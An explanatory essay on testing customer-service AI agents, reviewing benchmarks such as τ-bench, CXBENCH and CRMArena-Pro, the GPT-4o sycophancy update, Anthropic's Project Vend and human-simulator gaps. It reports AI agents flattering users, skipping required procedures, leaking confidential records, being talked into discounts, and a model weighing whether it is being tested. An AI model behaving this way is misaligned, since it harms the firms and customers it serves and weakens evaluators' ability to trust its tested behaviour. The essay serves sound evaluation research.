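Faulty tests are at least easy to correct once someone reads them carefully. Cuadron and colleagues released a revised version of the benchmark, and the later τ³-bench also fixes errors in earlier versions. But a firm that relies on a less popular test may be the first to check it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread doubts about whether they measured what they were meant to.

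### Customers played by a model

In most of these tests, a second language model plays the customer, because hiring people for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results hold when people play the customer.

The researchers ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent completed them, from never to always. They picked three from each level. Then they recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person the instructions for four of the 18 tasks. The participants chatted with the same GPT-4o agent, and the same software graded the results.

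With American participants, the agent succeeded 45% of the time. With simulated customers it averaged 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks from each level of success with those customers. The two averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five. Across all levels, the gap between success with people and with simulated customers averaged 15 percentage points.

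Part of that gap is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The hardest tasks would therefore have looked somewhat easier on a second try even with the same simulated customer.

Chance is much less likely to explain the differences between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%, although that age group included only 22 Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The overall gap between dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. A firm that tested its agent on a single simulated customer would not discover that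 the agent served some customers much worse than others.

The simulated customers were also more polite than people, using expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and they asked questions roughly twice as often. The choice of simulator also affects the score. The same agent completed 67% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so two published scores may differ only because the agents were tested with different simulators.

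The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find out what went wrong. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people came from participants who misunderstood something or did only part of what the instructions asked.

This doesn't necessarily excuse the agent, because real customers are vague and forgetful, and a good shop assistant asks what they mean. But the paid participants were running an errand that somebody else had invented, so they may make some mistakes that real customers wouldn't. A woman returning her own kettle is unlikely to forget that she wants her money back. Seshadri and colleagues also tested only one agent, built on a model from 2024.

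Neither the simulated customers nor the participants had much reason to cheat, unlike the customer who reportedly talked a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. Some tests do include customers who set out to manipulate the agent. Kang and colleagues, for example, also tried their agents on CRAFT, which simulates such customers. But a simulated customer is only as inventive as the model that plays it, and real customers can copy a trick that worked for somebody else.

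### The right result by a forbidden route

Suppose the kettle shop requires its agent to check a customer's identity before paying a refund. The agent skips the check and refunds £80 to the customer who bought the kettle. τ-bench would pass the agent because the database ends up correct. Nearly everyone who asks for a refund is the genuine customer, so an agent that never checks will nearly always reach the right result, and the shop will discover the problem only when a thief asks for a refund.

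A test that grades only the database can also mislead people about which mistakes matter. Cuadron and colleagues compared failed conversations with successful ones, separating steps that change the database, such as a refund, from those that only look something up. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. They conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the changes, which are only about one step in six. That is reasonable advice for preventing wrong refunds, but because the test mostly grades changes to the database, it was unlikely to show a large effect for lookups, even if a missing lookup was the identity check.

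Procedural requirements make up much of a firm's rules. Kang and colleagues estimate that the τ²-bench policies are 67% procedural for the airline, 98% for the telecoms company and nearly 100% for the shop. Some procedural mistakes produce a wrong result that the test catches, but many don't.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes JourneyBench, a benchmark built at the contact-centre company Observe.AI that scores agents on whether they follow the required steps. In its example, an agent that handles loan applications must verify the applicant's identity, check her credit, assess her finances and then assess the risk before deciding. If the agent skips the risk assessment and approves the loan, the applicant gets what she wanted, and the result is correct if she would have passed anyway, but the lender has still taken a risk it didn't know about.

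An agent scores zero on a JourneyBench conversation if it omits a required tool call, adds an unnecessary one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of details it entered correctly. Balaji and colleagues ran 703 simulated conversations with a shop, a lender and a telecoms company. GPT-4o averaged 0.56 out of 1 when it received the whole procedure at once, and 0.72 when software gave it one step at a time. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.65 with the step-by-step design, higher than GPT-4o's score without it.

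Most failures occurred when something went wrong in the conversation. If the customer supplied every detail and all the tools worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 whether it was given the whole procedure or single steps. When a required detail was missing, it scored 0.31 with the whole procedure and 0.53 with single steps, because agents that should have stopped often carried on. A shop that tests its agent only on customers who have their order number ready would see only the higher score. The scoring is harsh because a harmless extra lookup counts as much as a skipped risk assessment. Newer models would probably do better.

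In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and graded results and conduct separately. Their 120 tasks come from banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one, a bank customer disputes a payment. Under US rules, a bank that wants written confirmation of a dispute must tell the customer so when she reports it, and give her the address. Two agents can file identical disputes, but if one never mentions the written confirmation, the customer may not send it.

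Seven models made one attempt at each task. They reached the right result in 69% of the 840 attempts, but also met every requirement for how to get there in only 14%. So four out of five apparent successes violated at least one requirement. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Right result | Right result and compliant conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
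| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scores nearly the same as GPT-5.4 when only results count, but GPT-5.4 scores about eight times as high when conduct counts too. A test that scores only results can therefore hide progress as well as failure.

The proportion of violations depends heavily on what the researchers count. Missing one requirement, however minor, fails an attempt. In another version of the test, GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, instead of software doing so after the customer confirmed. Its compliant successes fell to 0.8%, but returned to 18.3% when the researchers stopped counting the rules about submission. A language model also made most of the judgments about conduct. It agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 conversations, and the expert confirmed 95% of the violations it reported, but the researchers had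 used those same conversations to refine it. The experts were software engineers, so a regulator might disagree with some of their readings of the law. These limitations are unlikely to turn 14% into 69%, but they do mean that a bank can't use the figures to predict how many of its customers an agent would harm.

### Confidentiality and a firm's own rules

Developers test their models for safety before release, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that these tests have mostly measured whether a model helps with harmful requests or flatters its user. Neither has much to do with a customer who asks what his neighbour ordered or what discount the shop gives its best clients. Such questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that refuses every request for bomb-making instructions could still answer the customer. Developers also can't test for all such failures in advance, because each firm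 has its own secrets and rules.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether agents protect confidential information. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, filled two of the company's systems with invented business records and had agents use them to answer questions. Some questions asked for other customers' personal details, some for internal figures, and some for company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. The correct response to all of these was to refuse.

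With the standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of the requests. The researchers then added an explicit instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. In single exchanges, GPT-4o refused 34% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24% and GPT-4o mini 63%, while Meta's Llama models stayed below 12%. The effect was usually weaker in longer conversations. The instruction also made some agents worse at answering ordinary customer questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 39% to 33%, though other models lost little or nothing.

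The agents almost never refused under the standard instructions, at least partly because of a deployment error, since nobody had told them to keep anything secret. A new employee would know without being told not to read out a stranger's phone number, but an agent might treat anyone who asks as a colleague. The second result is more serious, because most models still answered most of the requests after being told not to.

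The models Huang and colleagues tested are now old, so the percentages don't describe what a firm would buy today. Newer models may do better, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest ones broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, including rules about checking identity. A firm can also block a customer-facing agent from opening other customers' records, so that nobody can persuade the agent to reveal them. But it can't block access to a pricing rule that the agent needs to quote a price.

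Even a test built around a firm's rules may leave many of them out. Koren and colleagues, who work at IBM, had two language models search τ³-bench for tasks in which the customer's request would break a rule in the airline policy. By one model's count, 31% of the rules had at least three such tasks, and by the other's, 46% did. The disagreement shows that these counts are rough, but on either count an agent could ignore several of the airline's rules and lose few marks.

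### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed the company's checks but flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness. It also went through safety tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company released the update because the evaluation and trial results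 were good, despite the testers' concerns.

A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add one. The user trial measured the wrong thing, and more data couldn't have fixed that. If a model's fault is that it pleases people too much, people will rate it highly. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy.

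A shop could easily repeat this mistake by judging its chatbot on customer satisfaction. A chatbot that grants every refund request will get excellent ratings, and the shop won't notice the losses until someone checks the accounts.

### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic tried a more realistic test in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack.

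The customers soon learned to ask for discounts. Claude handed out discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices after the fact, and gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee asked whether a staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed that it didn't and announced that it would stop, but it began offering discounts again within days, and the shop lost money.

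Missing information probably doesn't account for all of these failures, since Claude could explain what was wrong with the discounts and still gave them. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business with better tools, including records of each item's cost. They had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Another copy of Claude acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to the procedures. The chief executive was of limited use because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

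The models also remained easy to mislead. They were ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

This is a single, atypical case, because the shop's customers were AI researchers who enjoy tricking a chatbot. A real shop's customers would probably be less determined. But the researchers had something to gain, could talk to each other, and kept coming back for weeks. A prepared task that ends after one conversation includes none of these conditions.

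### The model and the product around it

A tester may also evaluate something slightly different from what customers use. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote before the November 2026 US elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, including about one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

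Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the website. If so, the missing safeguards don't explain much in this case, but the objection is reasonable in general. An AI company can add a search tool, a filter or a link to official information to its own product, and a shop that rents the model won't necessarily get any of these.

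The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models inside different commercial products, using 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. These were professional tasks such as screening job applicants, so the gap may differ in customer service. The result is still a good reason for a shop not to rely on a developer's published score. The shop's own chatbot has different instructions, documents and tools, and nobody has tested that combination unless the shop has.

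Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

### Tests that nobody ran

It may be unfair to blame laboratory evaluations for most of the well-known incidents. Customer-service tests already look for wrong refunds, skipped identity checks, leaked records and agents that can be manipulated, and they find many cases of each. Firms could have found many of the failures without a benchmark. For example, staff at Aesthetify could have asked its chatbot what the two doctors were qualified in, and staff at the Chevrolet dealer could have tested whether theirs would agree to sell a car for a dollar.

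Outsiders can't be sure how much these firms tested, because few have published anything about it. But there is good evidence that limited testing is common. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that build AI products and found something similar.

Seven of the 27 companies had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and nine relied on a small set of good examples that somebody checked by hand. Only three had a structured set of test data with automatic grading. Developers at 19 companies did the testing as a side task. Seventeen companies (63%) reported low confidence that a new model or a changed instruction had made their product better, and two reported none.

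The survey is small, and all the companies in it had links to one start-up accelerator, which also helped produce the study. Lu and colleagues offer a method for building tests, so they have some interest in showing that companies need one. But these companies' business is selling AI, so a shop that rents a chatbot to answer customers' questions probably tests it less than they do.

Firms that deal with customers have a particular problem if they can't trust a model after an update. Developers keep replacing their models, and an update that improves average performance can break something that used to work. OpenAI missed this kind of change in GPT-4o despite doing far more testing than a shop could afford. A shop that tested its chatbot on 50 saved questions with known answers would at least notice if the chatbot began to approve returns it had refused the week before.

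### What no test before launch can rule out

Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000 would make about one a day in a shop with 1,000 customers a day. But the 130 airline conversations that Rabanser and colleagues ran with each model would have only a 12% chance of including such a mistake. A firm would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and a person or program would still have to recognise the mistake.

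Other failures have causes that don't exist yet when the firm runs its tests. An employee may later rewrite the returns page, the developer may update the model, or customers may start sharing a trick nobody at the shop had thought of. Simulated customers can repeat known tricks in many variations, but a firm can't write a task for a request it hasn't imagined. Much of what a shop expects from its staff is also unwritten, and a firm can't grade an agent against a rule it never wrote down.

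Testing could have caught the most common failures in the news. A firm could have found invented qualifications, outdated policies and discounts for anyone who asks by testing its own chatbot, and it could find skipped procedures and leaked records by grading conduct as well as results. These failures usually reach customers because nobody tested for them, or because somebody checked only the final result. Rare mistakes, later changes and new tricks require other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can do, regular checks of real conversations and a quick way to switch it off.

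Those checks need real conversations. A firm that keeps its model away from customers altogether avoids the rare failures but learns almost nothing about how often they would happen. It can gather some of that evidence, with less risk than a full release, by letting the model answer a small share of customers, setting a low limit on refunds, and having an employee read the transcripts the next morning.
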